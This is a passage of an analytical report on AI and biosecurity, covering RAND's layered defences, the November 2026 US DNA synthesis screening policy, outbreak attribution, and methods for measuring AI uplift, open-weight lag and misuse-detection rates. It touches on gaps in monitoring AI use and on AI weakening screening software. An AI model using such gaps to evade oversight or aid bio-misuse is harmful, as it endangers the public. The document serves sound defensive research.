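In its August 2026 strategy, RAND looks for ways to stop an attacker at each stage. The strategy concentrates on the worst cases, which Steph Guerra, its lead author, describes in a podcast from RAND (2026) as events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. RAND groups the strategy's nine measures into four lines of defence. Only some of the measures depend on seeing how people use a model.

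| Line of defence | Measures | If the model runs on a private machine |
|---|---|---|
| Managing access to information and AI tools | 3 | Works only before the model or data become public |
| Controlling materials | 1 | Still works |
| Detecting misuse early | 2 | Loses the model's logs, keeps warnings from other sources |
| Early warning of outbreaks, attribution and response | 3 | Still works |

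At least four of the nine measures therefore need no information about the model. The others still matter, because no single layer stops every attacker. If each of four layers stops half of all attackers and the layers fail independently, one attacker in 16 gets past all four. Without the layer that monitors the model, one in eight gets through.

Real layers may not fail independently. Suppose half the attackers are amateurs, whom each layer stops 90 per cent of the time, and half belong to well-funded groups, whom each layer stops 10 per cent of the time. Any one layer would still stop half of all attackers, but about a third would now get past all four, nearly all of them from the well-funded groups. This is why RAND wants different defences for different attackers. Cutting off materials may be enough to stop a lone individual, whereas a state is more likely to hold back if an attack costs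 more or is more likely to be traced to it.

Early detection also depends on combining information, because an unusual purchase may seem unimportant to the company that handles it, but several such signals can form a pattern. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reports RAND's conclusion that this requires a central system for sharing information, which no company or agency can provide alone. Such a system would face the same problem as misuse classifiers, since most unusual purchases come from legitimate scientists.

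Managing access to biological data also has a drawback for science. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that these data are openly available because people collect them to make discoveries and save lives. She proposes tiered access, which would reserve the data most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. This could protect future data, but not data that are already public.

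### What screening of DNA orders does

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. Chan and colleagues call this the step at which a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. Checking orders at this step doesn't require knowing whether the customer used a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook.

Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* how the company screens orders. It checks for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order. The supplier can ask for evidence that the laboratory and project are real, whereas a misuse classifier can assess only a conversation.

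Many suppliers follow a common procedure that their industry consortium developed, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing sales, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage to rivals that screen less. That helps explain why an industry would ask the government to regulate it.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leading DNA manufacturers in signing a June 2026 open letter that called for mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in the outcome, since screening would reduce the danger from AI models while DNA suppliers did most of the work, but these manufacturers signed despite that burden.

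### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House published a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA. The policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

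To qualify, a supplier must screen its orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified system has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has approved.

The voluntary system relied on companies to assess themselves. Under the new policy, NIST will write the standards and test both the screening systems and the suppliers. Flagged orders will also go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a refused order can lead to an investigation. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to check what their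 staff buy.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but he finds some of its key terms vague and thinks it will create a great deal of work for biosafety officers.

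Endy also worries that NIST has much to do in a short time without assured funding. This is a serious concern because the policy's main advance over self-assessment depends on NIST's tests. If the agency can't afford to run them or keep them current, the government will learn less from certification about how well a supplier screens.

The policy applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money. Esvelt hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers to the same standard, but NTI says the policy encourages this without enforcing it. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier in the American market and requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment. Even if Congress passed such a law early in 2027, the department might not issue the rules until early 2028. A later president could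 also revise the November policy, whereas only Congress could repeal a law.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has put screening into biotechnology legislation. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers adopt them to keep selling in the United States. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, describe worldwide uptake of screening as currently uneven.

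The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90 per cent of them to identify worrying sequences correctly in realistic tests. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that public disclosures should leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the system's coverage, because publishing the most informative figures could weaken the system.

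### Noticing an outbreak and finding its source

Disease surveillance is meant to detect attacks that nobody stopped. Clinics may report an unusual cluster of illness, and laboratories may find unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater or a known pathogen where it doesn't normally occur. These signals appear only after people have been infected, so surveillance can limit the damage from an attack but can't prevent the attack itself.

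How quickly a surveillance system detects an outbreak depends largely on how much of the population it covers. Suppose infections double every five days and the system notices an outbreak after 1,000 infections among the people it covers. If it covers everyone, detection takes about 50 days from the first infection. If it covers a tenth of the population and the disease spreads evenly, the outbreak must reach 10,000 infections before the system notices it. That takes about 17 days longer, and health services then face an outbreak ten times as large.

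Hospitals and wastewater plants serve different populations and look for different things, so no single percentage describes today's surveillance coverage well. Much of the 2026 discussion is about what governments still need to build. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) called on the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. AI could speed up the analysis of samples, but people still have to collect them. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also lists better surveillance and attribution among the most practical steps.

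Attribution, or finding out who caused an outbreak, can help authorities prevent another attack, and the prospect of being identified may deter the first one. Past cases show that it can be slow. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. They traced the outbreak to an accidental release from a weapons programme.

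The American anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and put 32,000 on preventive antibiotics, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI did not close the case until 2010. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the Biodefense Commission thinks that attribution has advanced since then but that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack. The Commission expects AI to make some agents harder to trace but also to improve the tools for tracing them.

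Even slow attribution can deter a government that expects to still be in power when the attacker is identified, though it won't deter a suicidal attacker. Guerra therefore sees early detection and attribution as a possible check on states, which she does not expect model safeguards to slow down.

A fast medical response might deter attackers too, since an attack that doctors can contain achieves less. Axios notes that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, and a Harvard report is named for the same idea, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). But the response is slow compared with an epidemic. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

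### Months against years

The history of DNA screening gives the clearest comparison between the speed of AI and that of institutions. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to a 2002 laboratory result that drew attention to the risk. The later dates come from official pages, NTI, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

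| Date | Step in the United States |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Private groups develop screening software for voluntary use |
| October 2023 | An executive order calls for screening rules for federally funded research |
| April 2024 | The White House issues a framework |
| April 2025 | The first parts of the framework are due to take effect |
| May 2025 | A new executive order tells agencies to revise or replace it |
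| November 2026 | The White House issues the new policy, 15 months after its deadline |
| October 2027 | The new policy is due to take full effect |

Full enforcement will come four years after the first executive order. If open-weight models continue to trail hosted ones by about four months, a capability that first appears in a hosted model in spring 2027 could be available for anyone to download before full enforcement begins. The claim that defences adapt more slowly than capabilities spread is therefore well supported for these rules.

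Politics caused much of the delay, though. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House released the original framework on 29 April 2024, six months after the first order. Had it taken effect on schedule a year later, the process would have taken about 18 months. That is still much longer than the open-weight lag, but it suggests a government could act in less than half the time the United States has taken.

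Guidance can be late even when a standard has a fixed deadline. A stricter screening standard was due on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. The White House replaced the framework about three weeks after the deadline.

Technical fixes can be much faster than legislation because a company can update its software without waiting for Congress. A study published in October 2025 showed that AI could weaken screening software, and companies had already written and released fixes by the time it appeared, according to the Hindustan Times. Each update also protects every order the company handles.

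Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders because physical infrastructure improves more slowly than computing. This is convincing for surveillance networks and vaccine factories, which take time to build, but they overlook that an attacker's laboratory is also physical infrastructure.

Comparing a four-month lag with a four-year rule may make the defenders' position look worse than it is. DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines, unlike misuse classifiers, work whichever model an attacker used, and governments don't have to rebuild them after every release. Defenders are most exposed while building these systems, and finishing sooner shortens that period however many models are released.

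These defences still need maintenance, because better AI design tools can make old screening methods less reliable. Monrad and colleagues, who have championed screening for years, accept that it could one day become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University already regards screening as only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

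## What data would test the claim?

Researchers know how to measure most of what the five links describe. The published evidence is best for prices and weakest for unmonitored use and companies' detection rates. To test a link fairly, researchers also need to decide in advance what result would count against it, because otherwise each side can read almost any number as support.

| Link | What to measure | Data so far | Data needed, and possible suppliers | Result that supports the link | Result that counts against it |
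|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price falls | Yearly cost of reaching a fixed score on a private biology test | Price series for general tests | The same series for biology, from Epoch AI and SecureBio | Cost falls severalfold a year | Cost stays flat for a year or more |
| 2. Dangerous biology gets cheap too | The same score at several token budgets | Scores at one generous setting | Scores at low and high budgets, from SecureBio or a government institute | Cheap models pass, or scores climb with the budget | Only the most expensive models pass |
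| 3. It escapes monitoring | Open-weight lag on biology tests; share of inference served without monitoring | A few comparisons; download counts | Tests of every major release, from CAISI or AISI; token counts from hosting companies | Lag stays under a year and the share holds or grows | Lag lengthens and the share shrinks |
| 4. Users gain real ability | Completion rates in repeated laboratory trials, with newer models and small local ones | One large trial, with models from mid-2025 | Regular trials, from Active Site or similar teams | Completion rises by 10 points or more | A trial rules out a rise of 10 points |
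| 5. Defences are slower | Detection rates and delays in independent audits; the protection gap | Companies' own figures; dates of laws | Audits, from outside experts with access to companies' systems | Audits find many misses or long delays; gaps are positive | Audits find few misses and short delays; gaps are negative |

The cut-offs are judgement calls. The 10-point cut-off for uplift comes from Righetti's scenario, in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus.

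### Prices and scores on a private test

A price series needs to track the price of reaching a fixed score. One candidate is 22.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Epoch AI reports as the average for expert virologists with internet access. Models passed that score by early 2025, so the series would show how quickly an older ability became cheap. Researchers would also need a higher score that only the newest models reach, since prices tend to fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score.

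The questions should also still separate good models from better ones. Ellison and colleagues looked for such questions with item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the same set of answers. A price series that relied on the easy questions could make it look as if biology in general had become cheap when only the easy part had.

Collecting the data would cost little. Running 100 questions at each of three token limits (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 per question) would use at most about 11 million tokens per model. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $110 per model, or $2,200 for 20 models. Getting access to private questions is harder. SecureBio has such questions and has used four sets of them to test a model before its release, with the model's reasoning set to "xhigh". It could repeat the tests at lower settings.

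On a test of 100 questions, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so researchers could easily miss a 5-point gain from ten times the computation in a single run. They can reduce this error by running each question several times and comparing results on the same questions with different amounts of computation.

Biological design tools need a separate data series because chatbot tests don't measure them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned website that will continuously track new tools and their potential for misuse. An earlier index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber". Repeated ratings would show whether the number of worrying tools is growing and how easily people can get them.

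### Use outside any company's view

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in biology, testers could give every major open-weight model the same private test as the hosted models. They can run the open-weight models on their own machines, so the questions don't leak. Developers could supply some of the results, but Paskov and colleagues found that few of them evaluate open-weight models thoroughly.

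The average lag between hosted and open-weight models should include cases where no open-weight model has caught up yet. If a hosted model passed a score 14 months ago and no open-weight model has matched it, the lag is at least 14 months. Leaving such cases out would make the average too short. Testers should also record when a model that fits on a home computer first reaches the score, since people who rent larger machines may leave payment records.

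The share of inference that nobody monitors is harder to estimate. Analysts could estimate the world's total inference from the number of chips in use and subtract what companies report serving under monitoring, but the result would be very sensitive to errors in the total. If companies report 85 units of monitored inference and the total is somewhere between 80 and 120, the unmonitored share could be anywhere from zero to 29 per cent.

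Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one person may download it many times and one copy may serve thousands of people. Token shares can also mislead, since a single software firm may use more tokens than a thousand private users. Surveys of biologists and biology students could show how many run models privately, although those with something to hide would be unlikely to answer truthfully.

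### From single trials to a series

Researchers have run several uplift trials, but the results can't yet be used to track change over time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early RAND trial that compared 15 teams, some of which had access to AI models from mid-2023. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Active Site later tested laboratory work, and Zhang and colleagues tested written and computing tasks. Both the models and the tasks changed between trials, so a difference in results could come from either.

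Chan and colleagues therefore warn against comparing such estimates directly. They want researchers to measure separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. They also want separate results for users with different levels of expertise.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Several wanted a shared library of tasks, which would make results comparable across teams and spread the work of designing them. But researchers might settle on tasks that are easy to measure instead of those that matter most.

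The comparison group is becoming harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops it supplied, yet four of the 76 people in its internet group reported using AI occasionally. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty after a trial, so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty.

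Models can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025, with only weeks left in the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version the same throughout. Researchers need the company's cooperation to do this with a hosted model, but not with an open-weight model, because they can keep using the same file.

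The most useful trial for the claim about cheap inference would compare a group with only the internet, a group with the internet and a leading hosted model, and a group with the internet and a small model running on an ordinary computer. If only the hosted model helped, companies could still monitor that help. Researchers could also randomly assign token budgets. Active Site's participants chose how much to use, so its results don't show what a larger budget would do.

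### Deciding in advance what counts

Amazon's researchers, working with Nemesys Insights, tried to settle the main definitions before testing. Gupta and colleagues defined a biology novice as someone who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Some of the humanities students in the Active Site trial might not have qualified under that definition because they had taken no relevant course.

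In the study, one group planned an attack with a model from the start, and another used only public tools. A third wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one on the second day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which group had written them. This design measured how much a model helps someone start a plan or improve an existing one. The study confirmed a material benefit for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

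In the test of revised plans, the group that used only public tools did not return on the second day, so the study can't show how much a plan would have improved from an extra day of work alone. Future trials could invite that group back to revise its plans without a model.

Researchers should also say what kind of attacker a trial is meant to represent. Zhang, in a taxonomy of threat actors separate from the novice trial, proposes specifying six attributes beforehand, including prior knowledge, money and time. Money and time are especially important here because they limit how many tokens an attacker can buy and how many answers they can test.

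*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting separate scores for people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. People using the model can score far below the model alone, as they did on some tests in the Scale AI study. When the difference is large, training or a better interface could increase uplift even if the model stays the same.

### How often, and how many people?

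In his post for METR, Righetti suggests running trials about every six months to check whether written tests still predict practical ability. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, a company could strengthen the safeguards on its hosted model. Righetti acknowledges that nobody can do that for open weights after release.

Trials of hosted models could still give some warning about open-weight ones. If open-weight models lagged hosted ones in biology by about four months, an experienced team could complete an eight-week trial of a new hosted model before open-weight models matched it. The team would need its laboratory, tasks and ethical approval ready.

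The number of participants depends on how large an effect the trial is meant to detect. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the completion rate without AI and *p*<sub>2</sub> the rate with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> people.

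Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430, participants in each group. The Active Site trial had 153 participants in total. The median study that Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110.

| Completion without AI and with it | People per group at the 5% level | People per group at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 730 |
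| 5% and 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 5% and 20% | 70 | 120 |

A trial the size of Active Site's can detect a rise of 15 points from a base of 5 per cent but will usually miss a rise of 5 points. Detecting the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario requires about 280 people in total. If costs grew in proportion to the number of participants, a trial of 860 people would cost about $11 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure would probably be lower. He also says it's easy to add another model once participants are in place. That is true if the same people use several models, but measuring each model's effect separately requires a different group for each.

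The last column of the table uses the stricter significance level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about cause and effect. This level reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and missing a real danger may be the worse mistake in a safety test. With Active Site's numbers, the chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 20 per cent would fall from about 80 to about 50 per cent.

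Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting the largest effect that their results don't rule out. A finding of "no significant difference" is reassuring only when that effect is too small to matter. Researchers can also track progress through each step of a task, as Hong and colleagues did, because many more people complete a step than finish the whole project. But a gain on individual steps matters less if nobody finishes the project.

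*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a study with too few participants for statistically significant results, but argues that watching how people work with AI is still useful. The Active Site transcripts support this argument, since they showed wrong advice that could not be seen in the success rates.

### Audits and the protection gap

Independent auditors could estimate what share of misuse a company detects by submitting prepared conversations as test cases through a set of accounts. They would have the company's permission but would not tell the staff who review flagged accounts. If the company caught 40 of 50 cases, its detection rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 67 to 89 per cent. The auditors could also record how long the company took to respond. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of misuse the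 auditors had thought to include.

A company's own count of detected cases can't replace an audit, because better monitoring also raises the count. If a company detects 20 per cent of 100 real cases one year and 50 per cent of 80 the next, its count doubles from 20 to 40, although misuse has fallen by a fifth.

Detection is only one defence. To compare the speed of any protective measure with the spread of a capability, define

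protection gap = date the measure takes effect − date the capability can first be used unmonitored.

When the gap is positive, people can use the capability for a period before that protection is in place. If defenders start work when the capability first appears in a hosted model, the gap equals *A* − *L*, where *A* is the time defenders need to prepare and *L* is the time until people can use the capability without monitoring. The gap is shorter if defenders start earlier.

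Suppose a hosted model first reaches a worrying score on 1 March 2027, and a new screening rule takes effect on 1 December 2027.

| Lag chosen | First unmonitored use | Protection gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, for open-weight models on rented machines | 1 July 2027 | 5 months |
| 12 months, for a model on a good home computer | 1 March 2028 | −3 months |
| 22 months, for a slower estimate of the same | 1 January 2029 | −13 months |

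The rule is five months late for someone who can rent suitable machines without monitoring, but three or more months early for someone who relies on a home computer. Both sides could therefore cite the same rule and the same hosted model as evidence. Anyone who reports a protection gap should state the attacker and the lag they assume.

The date a measure takes effect also needs a definition. A law may formally apply but cover only some suppliers, as the American policy on synthetic DNA does. A better date might be when, for example, 90 per cent of suppliers pass an independent test. Even then, a measure with a negative gap has arrived in time but may still fail to stop an attack.

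Defenders need to begin before researchers are certain about the capability. RAND warns that waiting until the risk is undeniable would leave a dangerous gap. Righetti similarly thinks companies should have safeguards tested and ready before a trial shows a need for them.

### What years without an attack can show

People sometimes treat the absence of AI-assisted attacks as evidence that the danger is small. It is weak evidence. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate is

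*r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After four years without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 attacks a year. After 20 years without one, it could still be as high as 0.15. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by the kind of attack he studied rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. It would take about 300 years without such an epidemic to rule out the higher figure.

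Twenty years without such an event would do little to show which of the two rates is right, because the chance of such a period is 97 per cent at the lower rate and 82 per cent at the higher one. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, whereas the claim is that the rate will rise as better models spread. Years without an event while models are weak would therefore be little evidence about the rate once models are strong.

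By the same rule, a company that caught all 50 test cases in an audit could still be missing up to about 6 per cent of similar ones. Auditors can reduce that uncertainty by sending more test cases, but nobody can ethically produce more attacks to study.

Tests of models have a similar limit. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A trial with enough participants can rule out a large effect for the people, model and tasks it covers, but not for other ways of using the model.

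### Secrecy, leaks and privacy

Some results could help an attacker, so researchers can't publish everything outsiders would need to check their findings. Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed 16 studies, including three that the researchers running them did not expect to publish, for security or commercial reasons. RAND plans to put summaries from its observatory on a public website and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments. The same approach could work for trials and audits, with scores and dates made public and transcripts shared only with vetted reviewers.

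Secret questions also protect a test from contamination, though testing a hosted model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. According to *Five Things* (2026), SecureBio keeps some questions in reserve and puts distinctive strings of text in its tests. If a model can later reproduce one of these strings, the test has probably leaked into its training data. Testers then need to replace the leaked questions and run some older models on the new ones, or the price series will no longer measure the same thing.

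Commercial confidentiality may be harder to overcome. Gupta and colleagues report that none of the company model reports checked by the STREAM standard's developers met all its criteria for chemical and biological tests. Companies may also want to hide how much their customers use a model or how often a classifier fails. Researchers can protect themselves by agreeing on publication rights before a study begins, but whether they get those rights depends on how much the company needs them.

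Privacy limits what AI companies should disclose, but they could publish monthly totals of flagged, reviewed and confirmed cases without releasing any conversations. Directly measuring AI use on people's own computers would require monitoring those computers, so that share of use will probably remain an estimate.

### Who plans to collect the data?

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher included the cost of inference in a list of about 400 research questions. Researchers who study prices have since answered much of that question for general tests, but they have not established what falling prices mean for dangerous biology.

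A joint project by RAND and METR could provide some of the missing data. RAND's *Canary* describes plans to develop ways of testing models before release and to share the results with other researchers. The project includes biosecurity, but RAND's description gives no schedule of tests, so it isn't clear which of the five links the project will measure. Its focus on models before release suits the second link best, while repeated tests of small open-weight models would be more useful for testing the third.

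Canary could also continue the kind of work that Steph Guerra of RAND calls "snapshots", limited tests of particular ways AI might help an attacker. A snapshot becomes more useful when researchers repeat the same tasks with a new model.

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab may become another source of data. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country has set up the lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the lab's job is to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. It might get access that independent researchers lack, but it would need to be free to publish unwelcome results about the companies that fund it.

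More money may not be enough to produce further trials. Righetti says the main barrier is finding skilled people, especially those who can organise them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has also struggled to hire enough researchers, and that the number of people able to evaluate models independently isn't growing fast enough.
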